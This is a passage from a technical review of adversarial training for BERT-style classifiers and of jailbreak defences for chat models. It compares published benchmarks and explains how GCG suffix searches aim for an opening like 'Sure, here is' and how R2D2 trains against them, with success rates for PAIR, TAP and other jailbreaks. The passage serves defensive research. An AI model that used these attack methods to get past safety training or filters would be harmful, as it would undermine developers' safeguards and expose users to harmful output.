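ALUM, the pre-training method of Liu and colleagues, instead limits the change in each number of an embedding to 0.00001. An embedding in the standard version of BERT has 768 numbers, so it can move by at most 0.00001 × √768, or about 0.00028.

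Altinisik and colleagues don't say whether their limit of 0.003 applies to a token or to a whole text, so the table below includes both readings. It assumes a text of 200 tokens.

| Method | Stated budget | Largest L2 length for the text | Shift per token if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALUM | 0.00001 per number | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| PGD-AT and LDS, if the limit covers the text | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
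| PGD-AT and LDS, if the limit covers each token | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| PGD and FreeLB, smallest budget | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| PGD and FreeLB, middle budget | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| PGD and FreeLB, largest budget | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |

If the limit applies to the whole text, the perturbations in Altinisik's benchmark were less than a third as long as the smallest budget in Li's. That budget had raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News by less than three points. The smaller budget in Altinisik's benchmark could explain why PGD-AT gave so little protection, but not why it made TextFooler more successful.

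The search in Altinisik's benchmark also multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed rate, without rescaling it to length 1. A confident model has a very small gradient. With a gradient of length 0.001 and a rate of 0.1, for example, a step would move only 0.0001, however large the budget was. The perturbations may therefore have been even shorter than the limit. Neither the lack of rescaling nor the budget is a proven cause, because Altinisik and colleagues didn't vary either one.

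### Word swaps go further than the budget

A budget that is large by these standards may still be small compared with a word swap. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) say this in *SemRoDe* about a budget of 0.5, which they treat as a normal perturbation size in adversarial training. They point out that attackers have to preserve a text's meaning but don't have to stay within any distance in the embedding space. Word swaps therefore often exceed the budget, as in the earlier example of "good" and "fine".

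Neither benchmark reports how far apart BERT's tokens are. Suppose the distance between a word and its substitute is 1 and an attack replaces four words. The combined change then has a length of √4 × 1 = 2, which is twice the largest budget in Li's experiments and nearly 700 times the budget of 0.003.

A budget large enough to reach other tokens creates a different problem, because the nearest token in the direction of the gradient may not be a synonym. Formento and colleagues ran the FreeLB++ search on a news item about Tiger Woods for about 30 steps with a step size of 5, then converted the result back into tokens. The phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". The model became less robust when they trained it with so many steps that tokens often changed, which agrees with the decline Li and colleagues saw after 30 steps.

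They also tested FreeLB++ on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short snippets from film reviews, with 30 steps and attack limits close to those in Li's benchmark. The large gains on AG News and IMDB didn't carry over. BERT's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 16.4% under TextFooler and from 21.2% to 26.6% under PWWS, but fell from 32.6% to 32.4% under BERT-Attack and from 5.8% to 3.8% under TextBugger. With only 500 test texts, most of these changes are within sampling error.

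SemRoDe, the method that Formento's team proposes, trains on real word swaps. It works as follows:

1. It uses an existing attack, such as TextFooler, to alter 10% of the training texts once.
2. It runs the model on the clean and altered texts and takes the internal vector that summarises each text.
3. It measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its simplest form, MMD is the squared distance between the two groups' averages.
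4. It trains the model to lower the ordinary loss on clean texts and this distance together.

For example, if the clean vectors average (1.0, 0.5) and the altered ones average (0.4, 0.9), the distance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training reduces this distance so that altered texts no longer form a separate group that the classifier can't classify reliably.

When SemRoDe used TextFooler to alter its training texts, BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose to 39.0% under TextFooler, 37.8% under PWWS, 44.6% under BERT-Attack and 28.6% under TextBugger. Training on BERT-Attack's examples instead gave 40.0% under TextFooler, although the two attacks' lists of substitutes for a word overlap by only 3.6% on average.

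These results don't prove that embedding methods fail because of distance. Formento and colleagues also trained on TextFooler's altered texts in two more common ways. Adding them to the training set gave 11.8% accuracy under TextFooler, and giving them a separate labelled loss gave 18.4%. Both methods covered the same kind of large word swaps, so they should have worked much better if that coverage were enough. Most of the gain came from the MMD penalty, and its form mattered too, since replacing MMD with a plain L2 distance lowered accuracy to 8.0%.

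### One step and longer training

Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether the search needs many steps. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, they compared the perturbation from a single gradient step with the one from several. The two perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of dimensions, compared with about 50% for two random perturbations.

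The later steps mostly continue in the direction of the first, so the total perturbation comes close to tα, the maximum length in Li's bound. This suggests that the 30 steps of FreeLB++ worked mainly by making the perturbation longer, and that one long step might do nearly as well. But two perturbations can have the same signs and still differ in how much they move each number.

Yang and colleagues based Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) on this finding. FAT takes one step of length 0.2. It starts from a small random shift in the same direction as the perturbation it found for the same text in the previous epoch, because 77% to 97% of the signs stay the same from one epoch to the next.

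Training with a five-step PGD search takes six backward passes through the model for each text, five to find the perturbation and one to update the parameters. FAT takes two, so ten epochs of PGD and 30 epochs of FAT both take 60 backward passes per text. The table compares accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training | IMDB, RoBERTa | DBpedia, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| PGD | 49.4% | 66.5% |
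| FAT with a random start | 71.0% | 90.8% |
| FAT | 74.4% | 92.0% |

Most of FAT's advantage seems to come from the extra epochs. With BERT on IMDB, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 37.8% after 10 epochs to 70.8% after 30. On AG News, it rose from 37.1% to 62.3%. When Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs, it did slightly better than the random-start version of FAT and slightly worse than full FAT. Accuracy on ordinary text levels off after a few epochs, so a developer who watches only that number may stop training long before the model is as robust as it could be.

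Training length may therefore explain part of the conflict between the benchmarks. According to Yang and colleagues, Li's team trained PGD for ten epochs, while Altinisik and colleagues report fine-tuning times for four epochs. Training length may also explain why FreeLB++ did so badly on Rotten Tomatoes. Seven epochs on 8,500 snippets give the model about 60,000 training examples, while ten epochs on AG News give it 1.2 million. The effect of longer training is well supported for FAT, but its role in the other studies is conjecture because none of them reports robustness after different numbers of epochs.

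FAT's results also weaken the argument from distance. If its step of 0.2 is spread equally across a 200-token review, each token moves by about 0.014, far less than the 0.5 that Formento and colleagues call small. FAT still protects well against an attack that swaps whole words. Training inside a small region may also make the model's predictions change more slowly outside it, though nobody in these studies measured that. Enlarging the region didn't help: FAT's robustness was highest with a budget of 0.2, changed little between 0.1 and 0.4, and clearly fell as the budget approached 1.

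FAT gave BERT little protection against MAYA, an attack that rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words. Under this attack, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 4.3% after ordinary training and 8.8% after FAT.

### Differences in the loss

Altinisik and colleagues define PGD-AT with an objective that adds the loss on the perturbed text to the loss on the clean text. The objective that Li and colleagues give for PGD and FreeLB contains only the loss on the perturbed text. Training may therefore have pushed Li and colleagues' models more strongly to resist perturbations, but neither team compared the two versions.

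The choice between labelled and label-free losses can't explain the conflicting PGD results on IMDB, because both teams used labels there. But it may explain why LDS usually did worse than PGD-AT in Altinisik's benchmark. Altinisik and colleagues studied this choice with a simple model, the straight line y = θx, where training has to find the slope θ.

Suppose there is one data point, with x = 1 and y = 0.5, and the perturbation is fixed at 0.2. Ordinary training gives a slope of 0.5. The labelled loss asks the line to pass as close as it can to 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 1.2, which gives:

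θ = (1 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5) / (1² + 1.2²) = 1.1 / 2.44 = 0.45

The label-free loss asks for the prediction to change as little as possible between x = 1 and x = 1.2. That adds a penalty of (0.2θ)², which pulls the slope towards zero wherever the data lie:

θ = (1 × 0.5) / (1² + 0.2²) = 0.5 / 1.04 = 0.48

In 25 runs on randomly generated data, the slopes varied less under the labelled loss. The team took this as a sign of robustness and predicted that PGD-AT would be more robust than LDS. PGD-AT was more robust in six of the eight comparisons using BERT, the exceptions being TextFooler on IMDB and PSO on Rotten Tomatoes. This agreement only modestly supports the explanation, because a line with one parameter is a weak guide to a model with millions.

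### What the attacker is allowed to do

Limits on attackers can create or hide differences between defences. On Rotten Tomatoes, Formento and colleagues varied how many substitutes TextFooler could consider for each word. The figures are accuracy under attack.

| Substitutes per word | Ordinary BERT | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% |
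| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% |

SemRoDe appears to have no effect when only one substitute is allowed, but its advantage is nearly 26 points with 50 substitutes, the limit in Li's benchmark.

The rule against using the attacker's list of substitutes also affected Li's ranking. When Li and colleagues lifted the rule, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. FreeLB++ still scored higher than both, but by a smaller margin.

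How SAFER combines its predictions mattered more. It can average the model's scores over altered copies of the input or let each copy vote for a label. It scored 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++. Li and colleagues used averaging in the main comparison because voting hides the information that these attacks need. Suppose a word swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 90% to 80% in every copy. An attacker who sees the average knows that the swap helped, but one who sees only the votes sees no change and may give up on a promising word. The high score with voting could therefore be due to weakened attacks rather than a stronger defence.

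Altinisik and colleagues name their attacks but don't state limits on edits or queries. Looser limits seem unlikely to explain why PGD failed in their tests. TextFooler succeeded less often against their ordinary BERT on IMDB than against Li's (80.6% vs. 88.8%), so the attack wasn't obviously stronger. And PGD training helped on both datasets in the table above when Yang and colleagues ran TextFooler with its default settings, without the extra limits in Li's benchmark. But a limit can affect defended and undefended models differently, as in the SemRoDe results, and neither benchmark's team tested its models under the other's attack settings.

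## Does adversarial training reduce accuracy on ordinary text?

Researchers expected a trade-off because adversarial training had made image classifiers harder to fool but worse at recognising ordinary pictures. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) gives typical figures. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, adversarial training raised robustness by about 40% and lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. On AG News articles, it raised the robustness of models like BERT by about 10% and their clean accuracy by about 1%.

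Adversarial training that perturbs embeddings can raise accuracy on ordinary text. Miyato and colleagues reported such gains in 2016, and ALUM later improved BERT on every test in its main comparison. Altinisik and colleagues also found gains in their 2022 benchmark, though they believed they were the first to report them. The evidence on methods that edit words is less consistent.

### One method with opposite effects

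In Yoo and Qi's experiments, A2T training raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.97% to 94.49%, which is about 130 more correct answers on the 25,000 test reviews. In the 2022 benchmark, the same method lowered accuracy from 93.49% to 92.59%, or about 225 fewer correct answers.

Both changes are larger than the roughly 0.2 points that would typically arise by chance from the choice of test reviews. Accuracy also varies between training runs. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times with different random seeds, while Altinisik and colleagues don't say how many runs they did.

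The two set-ups appear similar. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 reviews and kept 5,000 for validation. Altinisik and colleagues say they used the original settings, and their running times are consistent with this. Their A2T training took 1,522 minutes longer than ordinary training. At about 6 seconds per altered text, that is enough time for about 15,200 altered texts, close to the 15,000 that A2T's usual schedule requires for 25,000 reviews, since it adds 20% of the training set in each of three epochs.

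The other methods help to narrow down the cause. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy in both studies.

| Training | IMDB, Yoo and Qi | IMDB, Altinisik and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes, Yoo and Qi | Rotten Tomatoes, Altinisik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 93.49% | 85.40% | 85.27% |
| SSMBA | 93.94% | 93.49% | 85.33% | 85.24% |
| Back-translation | 93.97% | 93.44% | 85.65% | 84.96% |
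| A2T | 94.49% | 92.59% | 85.61% | 83.58% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.05% | 92.70% | 83.80% | 83.90% |
| BERT-Attack | – | 92.63% | – | 84.61% |
| LDS | – | 93.24% | – | 86.49% |
| PGD-AT | – | 93.80% | – | 86.59% |

The two teams' scores differ by less than 0.7 points for four of the five methods they both tested. For the fifth, A2T, they differ by 1.9 points on IMDB and 2.0 on Rotten Tomatoes. A general difference in how the teams trained BERT would have affected the other methods too, so the gap probably comes from how each team ran A2T.

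The filters that discard poor synonyms are one possible explanation. If the 2022 benchmark used looser filters, they would have let through more altered texts with the wrong label. They would also have made the A2T attack more successful, and it did succeed more often there against ordinary BERT (59.5% compared with 42.9%). This is only a guess, because Altinisik and colleagues don't list their filter settings.

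Yoo and Qi tested A2T on four datasets with BERT and RoBERTa, and accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. It fell on SNLI, by 0.1 points for BERT and 0.4 for RoBERTa. The gain doesn't seem to come from having more training texts, since SSMBA and back-translation added about as many texts as A2T and left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar reviews

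Both teams also tested their film-review classifiers on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. This checks whether a model has learned to recognise opinions in general or only the habits of film reviewers.

| Training | Trained on IMDB, Yoo and Qi | Trained on IMDB, Altinisik and colleagues | Trained on Rotten Tomatoes, Yoo and Qi | Trained on Rotten Tomatoes, Altinisik and colleagues |
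|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.13% | 91.24% | 90.60% | 87.06% |
| SSMBA | 91.59% | 91.17% | 89.49% | 87.72% |
| Back-translation | 91.73% | 91.50% | 89.46% | 87.77% |
| A2T | 92.50% | 89.97% | 88.45% | 83.62% |
| A2T-MLM | 90.67% | 89.15% | 85.32% | 81.79% |
| BERT-Attack | – | 90.04% | – | 80.41% |
| LDS | – | 92.09% | – | 81.80% |
| PGD-AT | – | 92.11% | – | 88.16% |

In both studies, A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp when BERT was trained on Rotten Tomatoes, by 2.2 points in one and 3.4 in the other. But across Yoo and Qi's eight comparisons, A2T raised accuracy on unfamiliar text in six. For example, accuracy rose from 88.31% to 89.24% for a BERT model trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, and from 73.34% to 73.79% for one trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI.

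Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings gives the best accuracy. Their PGD-AT results support this, since PGD-AT beat ordinary training in all four tests. LDS, the label-free method, is a large exception. After training on Rotten Tomatoes, it beat ordinary BERT on that dataset but scored 81.80% on Yelp, compared with 87.06% for ordinary BERT. PGD-AT perturbed the same embeddings within the same budget, so the difference between the two methods' results must come from the loss function or from chance.

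The label-free loss may have made the model rely more heavily on cues that work for short film-review snippets but not for restaurant reviews, though Altinisik and colleagues didn't test this. Chance may also have played a large part, since even the two ordinary BERT models trained on Rotten Tomatoes differ by 3.5 points on Yelp.

### Substitutions that change the meaning

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in word-level training to substitutions that change a text's meaning, making its label wrong. Back-translation and SSMBA use more of the context, so they should make fewer of these mistakes. Accuracy on IMDB barely changes with either method, which is consistent with this explanation.

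Yoo and Qi's comparison of A2T with A2T-MLM is a more direct test, because both methods search the same way but A2T-MLM's substitutes are less likely to keep the meaning. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy on the original task in all eight comparisons and on unfamiliar text in seven of eight.

Accuracy dropped most on SNLI, by 2.4 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 on the review datasets. In SNLI, changing one word can easily change the answer. "A woman is playing a guitar" implies "A woman is playing an instrument", but it no longer does if a masked language model replaces "instrument" with "violin".

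The number of wrong labels depends heavily on the quality of the substitutes. In each adversarial epoch, altered texts make up a sixth of the training texts. If a tenth of the altered texts have the wrong label, the errors affect 1.7% of the training texts, and if half do, they affect 8.3%.

This explanation fits Yoo and Qi's results well, but not those of Altinisik and colleagues. In the 2022 benchmark, A2T did slightly worse than A2T-MLM on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, although its substitutes should have been better, but it beat A2T-MLM on Yelp by 0.8 and 1.8 points. The comparison also changes two things at once, because A2T-MLM lacks A2T's check on the similarity between the old word and the new one. Neither team asked people to check the labels.

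### More specialised neurons

Wrong labels may explain why some word-level methods reduce accuracy, but not why PGD-AT improves it. Altinisik and colleagues looked for a reason inside BERT, asking whether embedding perturbations had taught it more about language or only helped it memorise the training data.

They couldn't easily study their sentiment classifiers this way, because the same word can appear in both positive and negative reviews. Instead, they trained new BERT models to label each word's part of speech. For each label, they found the five neurons (single numbers in the model's internal vectors) most closely associated with it. They listed the words that activated these neurons most strongly and counted how many belonged to that part of speech.

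| Part of speech | Ordinary | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb, such as "might" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Present-tense verb, such as "runs" | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
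| Verb ending in "-ing" | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

Altogether, 46% of the words matched for ordinary BERT, 53% for LDS and 66% for PGD-AT. Altinisik and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons, which they say explains the higher accuracy.

The counts are too small to be strong evidence. Each covers between 5 and 18 words, and the table includes only eight parts of speech. PGD-AT did better than ordinary training on six of them and worse on two. For past-tense verbs, the ordinary model's neurons responded to words such as "restored" and "began", while PGD-AT's responded to "expire" and "become", which are verbs but not in the past tense.

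Altinisik and colleagues got a different ranking in a second test, where they tried to predict the labels from only the ten highest-ranked neurons. Ordinary BERT scored 34.2%, LDS 38.6% and PGD-AT 35.3%. PGD-AT had gained the most accuracy in the sentiment experiments, but here it scored only 1.1 points higher than ordinary BERT.

The link to those experiments is also indirect. The neurons come from models trained to label parts of speech, and Altinisik and colleagues don't report whether adversarial training made those models more accurate. Even a clear increase in specialisation would not show that it caused the gain on film reviews.

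### Staying near the data manifold

Another explanation concerns where perturbations move the data. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most random grids of pixels look like static, and most random lists of embeddings don't resemble any sentence. Researchers call the region near real data the data manifold. They often compare it to a sheet of paper in a room, because the room has three dimensions but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the sheet.

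Real inputs are thought to lie near a surface within the space of possible inputs, and a perturbation can move an input along that surface or off it. According to the manifold conjecture, training on points along the surface improves accuracy because they resemble inputs the model will meet, while training on points off it improves robustness because the model's earlier training did not cover them. This would explain the accuracy gains on text if perturbed embeddings stay closer to the surface than perturbed pixels do. Liu and colleagues conjectured that they do, but did not measure it.

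Some theoretical work supports the idea that the direction of a perturbation matters. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner et al. (2025) find that a model can defend against perturbations in some directions without losing accuracy. They studied a simplified mathematical model, so the result shows only that the trade-off is avoidable in principle.

Altinisik and colleagues tried to measure the manifold in their 2024 preprint. They estimated its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe the data, at each layer of several models. Their method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the larger distance divided by the smaller one and I is the intrinsic dimension, μ follows the distribution:

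f(μ) = I μ^−(I + 1)

The average of ln μ is then 1/I. If a typical point has neighbours at distances of 0.50 and 0.55, ln μ is ln 1.1, or 0.095, so the intrinsic dimension is about 10. With more dimensions, the two distances become more nearly equal.

The preprint normalises this estimate by dividing it by the number of values in the layer's vectors. If the data have an intrinsic dimension of 20 in a layer with 768 values, a random step has on average 2.6% of its squared length along the manifold. With an intrinsic dimension of 200, the share is 26%. A low normalised dimension should therefore make a perturbation more likely to leave the manifold.

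To check this, the team approximated each layer's manifold by the directions in which ordinary data vary most, and measured how far each adversarial example lies from it. If ordinary data vary only along the first axis, an example at (2.0, 0.3) is 0.3 away from that axis, so its error is 0.3.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the normalised dimension fell from the early layers to the later ones, and adversarial examples moved further off the manifold. The trend was reversed in three image classifiers and in the decoders Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which generate text one token at a time. This matches the accuracy results, because perturbing BERT's embeddings would mostly produce examples near the manifold, which help accuracy, while perturbing pixels would mostly produce examples off it.

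The team attacked BERT and RoBERTa with TextFooler, image classifiers with PGD, and decoders with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of odd tokens to a prompt, which is a much larger change than TextFooler's few synonyms. Some of the contrast between model families may therefore come from the attacks.

BERT's early errors could also look small because of the vector the preprint measured, whatever the shape of the manifold. That vector summarises the whole text, but it starts out nearly the same for every input and takes on the text's meaning layer by layer. The preprint uses this effect to explain why some image models and decoders show their largest errors slightly after the first layer.

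### SMAAT

The preprint uses these measurements to choose where to perturb a model. Its method, Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training (SMAAT), works as follows:

1. It estimates the normalised intrinsic dimension of each layer once, before adversarial training.
2. It picks the layer with the lowest value, or the latest such layer if there is a tie.
3. For each training text, it runs the model up to that layer and uses PGD to find a harmful perturbation of the layer's vector.
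4. It trains the rest of the model on the perturbed vector and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the chosen layer was always the last, just before the classifier. The table compares SMAAT with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. Accuracy under attack is the average across PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy: ordinary | FreeLB++ | SMAAT | Under attack: ordinary | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
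|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

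SMAAT's clean accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of ordinary training, while its accuracy under attack rose greatly. FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy in four of six cases, as the manifold account predicts, but lowered it on Yelp for both models. For BERT on AG News and IMDB, its scores under TextFooler and BERT-Attack are identical to those in Li and colleagues' benchmark. If the team copied them from there, the gains in clean accuracy on those datasets come from comparing models that different researchers trained.

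A simpler explanation for SMAAT's stable accuracy is that it trains only the final classifier, so the vectors the classifier receives are exactly those of the ordinary model. FreeLB++ retrains the whole model, so its accuracy can rise or fall much more.

This also makes the jump in robustness surprising, because word swaps still move the text's internal vector as far as they did before. The new classifier may draw a better boundary between the classes. Or it may give probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that an attacker can't tell which swaps are working. An attack designed for this defence would help tell these two explanations apart.

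The same pattern appeared in two other uses. The first was safety filters, which are small classifiers that detect harmful prompts before they reach a chat model. On a dataset of human preferences about harmful and helpful responses, FreeLB++ raised BERT's clean accuracy from 95.4% to 98.6%, while SMAAT left it at 95.4%. When GCG altered the harmful prompts, the ordinary BERT filter caught 26.4% of them, the one trained with FreeLB++ caught 48.5%, and the one trained with SMAAT caught 51.6%. For RoBERTa, the corresponding figures were 0.3%, 34.0% and 96.8%.

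The second was a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a question. FreeLB++ raised the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top 100 results from 79.7% to 81.8%, while SMAAT lowered it to 79.5%. After an attacker planted ten adversarial passages, the top 100 results contained none of them for 22.2% of questions with the ordinary retriever, 60.7% with FreeLB++ and 97.1% with SMAAT.

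A better test of the theory keeps the training the same and changes only the perturbed layer. Altinisik and colleagues did this with BERT on Yelp, testing eight different layers with three PGD steps and five epochs for each. Perturbing later layers gave steadily more robustness against TextFooler, as they had predicted. But clean accuracy stayed about the same whichever layer they perturbed, although under the theory, perturbing the early layers should have improved it.

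*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, reports minimal loss of accuracy for models like BERT in its abstract, whereas the preprint said that accuracy improves or stays the same. The two versions also differ on compute. The preprint says SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, while the published abstract says it cuts GPU time by 25–33%.

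In image classifiers and decoders, by contrast, intrinsic dimension is lowest in the early layers, so the theory predicts that perturbing the last layer should do little to improve robustness. The team tested this with an image model on CIFAR-10 and with Llama-2-7B on SST-2, and both were about as robust as after ordinary training. Perturbing the early layers should make decoders more robust but somewhat less accurate. Most chat models are decoders, and developers who train them on continuous perturbations do report some loss of helpfulness.

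## Training chat models on searched attack prompts

The word-level defences described so far are designed for attackers who must preserve a text's meaning. Someone who wants a chat model's help with fraud can type anything that gets the model to answer, including nonsense. This changes the attack, the definition of failure and the goal of training.

### From wrong labels to harmful answers

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that limiting attacks to small perturbations makes little sense for chat models. People don't check the inputs, so an attacker gains nothing by making a change hard to notice. The only limit on an attack's length is the model's context window. They suggest instead limiting how many times an attacker can run the model.

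Failure is also harder to define for a chat model than for a classifier. A classifier fails when its label changes, but someone has to decide which of a chat model's answers count as harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 400 harmful text requests. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the request or clearly tries to, even if the code it writes has errors. A fine-tuned language model classifies most of the answers, and its results matched human judgments 93.2% of the time.

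The training target is now a refusal. A model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak and be useless, much like the classifier that labels every review positive. Developers therefore train on harmful and ordinary requests together:

total loss = α × (loss on attacked harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on ordinary requests)

The first loss is low when the model refuses, and the second is low when it answers helpfully. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

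### What the search optimises

GCG, which adds a string of odd tokens to the end of a prompt, is the attack behind most of this work. It can't directly measure how harmful a whole answer will be, so it uses a stand-in, the probability that the model starts its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search minimises:

−log p(t | x + s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix added to it, and t is the agreeable opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.004, and the loss is 5.52. If a new suffix raises the token probabilities to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.02.

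Like HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps will help. It then runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the best one, which makes it stronger than HotFlip but much slower.

### Early doubts about cost

Jain and colleagues doubted that such a search could run during training. Adversarial training for images uses fewer than ten gradient steps per update, while a single GCG attack needed thousands of model evaluations and could take hours. They estimated that a GCG attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image model.

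They therefore used harmful prompts written by people as a substitute. While fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, they included these prompts 20% of the time and trained the model to refuse them. GCG succeeded 96% of the time with or without the prompts. When they instead added the prompts in 500 further training steps on a finished model, GCG's success rate was 95%.

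This is weak evidence against adversarial training. The method did not search for prompts that fooled the model being trained, so it was closer to plain data augmentation. The models also learned little about refusing, since they still answered 94% and 89% of harmful requests even without an attack.

A second version also pushed the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset. The model collapsed, repeating words such as "cannot" in response to most instructions. Using fewer harmful prompts didn't fix the problem.

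### R2D2's pool of prompts

Mazeika and colleagues made the search fast enough to use in training by not starting it from scratch each time. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), works as follows:

1. It creates a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening of a harmful answer.
2. In each round, it draws eight prompts at random and improves each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
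3. It trains the model on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations, and keeps the improved prompts in the pool.
4. Every 50 rounds, it resets 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

Over 500 rounds, this comes to 20,000 GCG steps. Jain and colleagues used 500-step searches in their tests, and running a new search of that length for every prompt in every round would have taken 2 million steps. The saving depends on the model changing slowly enough that a prompt that worked in one round is a good starting point later. FAT relies on the same idea when it reuses the direction of the previous epoch's perturbation.

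R2D2 adds three losses together. The "away" loss, −log(1 − p(t | x)), penalises the harmful opening t, where x is now the whole attack prompt. The "toward" loss is −log p(r | x), where r is a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary loss on conversations.

If the model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.05, the away loss is 1.61 and the toward loss is 3.00. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11. The away loss is then close to its minimum of zero, so it has little further effect on the model. The loss in the second version that Jain and colleagues tried had no minimum, so training could keep lowering it by making harmful answers less likely. That may be why their model collapsed, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

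### How far R2D2's protection reached

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The table shows attack success rates for some of the 16 text attacks they ran.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix, as in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Searches for a suffix, choosing candidates differently | 60.5% | 5.5% |
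| Human jailbreaks | Puts the request into templates people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves hand-written jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | A model writes prompts based on earlier ones | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | A model repeatedly rewrites the prompt | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | A model explores a branching set of prompts | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 nearly stopped the attacks that search for odd strings of tokens, but did little against PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes the prompts. The drop in TAP's success rate is so small that it could be due to chance. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several different kinds of attack.

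R2D2's low GCG score doesn't seem to come only from gradients that mislead the search. Suffixes that GCG had found on other models, without using R2D2's gradients, succeeded 61.1% of the time against Zephyr and never against R2D2.

But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful, not to avoid harmful answers, so R2D2 added both ordinary refusal training and adversarial training. With no attack, Zephyr answered 83% of the 200 simplest requests, and the R2D2 model answered 1%. Training a version to refuse the same requests without GCG prompts would separate the two effects.

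Llama 2 7B Chat's developers had trained it against prompts written by human testers. GCG succeeded against it 32.5% of the time, more often than against R2D2, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded only 9.3% of the time. R2D2's training on searched token strings therefore protected better against similar strings than Llama 2's training did, but less well against fluent prompts.

R2D2 also had trouble refusing harmful requests that came with background text. Without any attack, it still answered 48% of them, down from Zephyr's 86%. It had apparently learned to refuse short, direct requests better than requests that depend on context.

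On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues say R2D2 preserves general performance. They compared its robustness with Zephyr's but its MT-Bench score with Mistral's, so the half-point gap is only a rough measure of how much adversarial training lowered the score.

### Short suffixes against long ones

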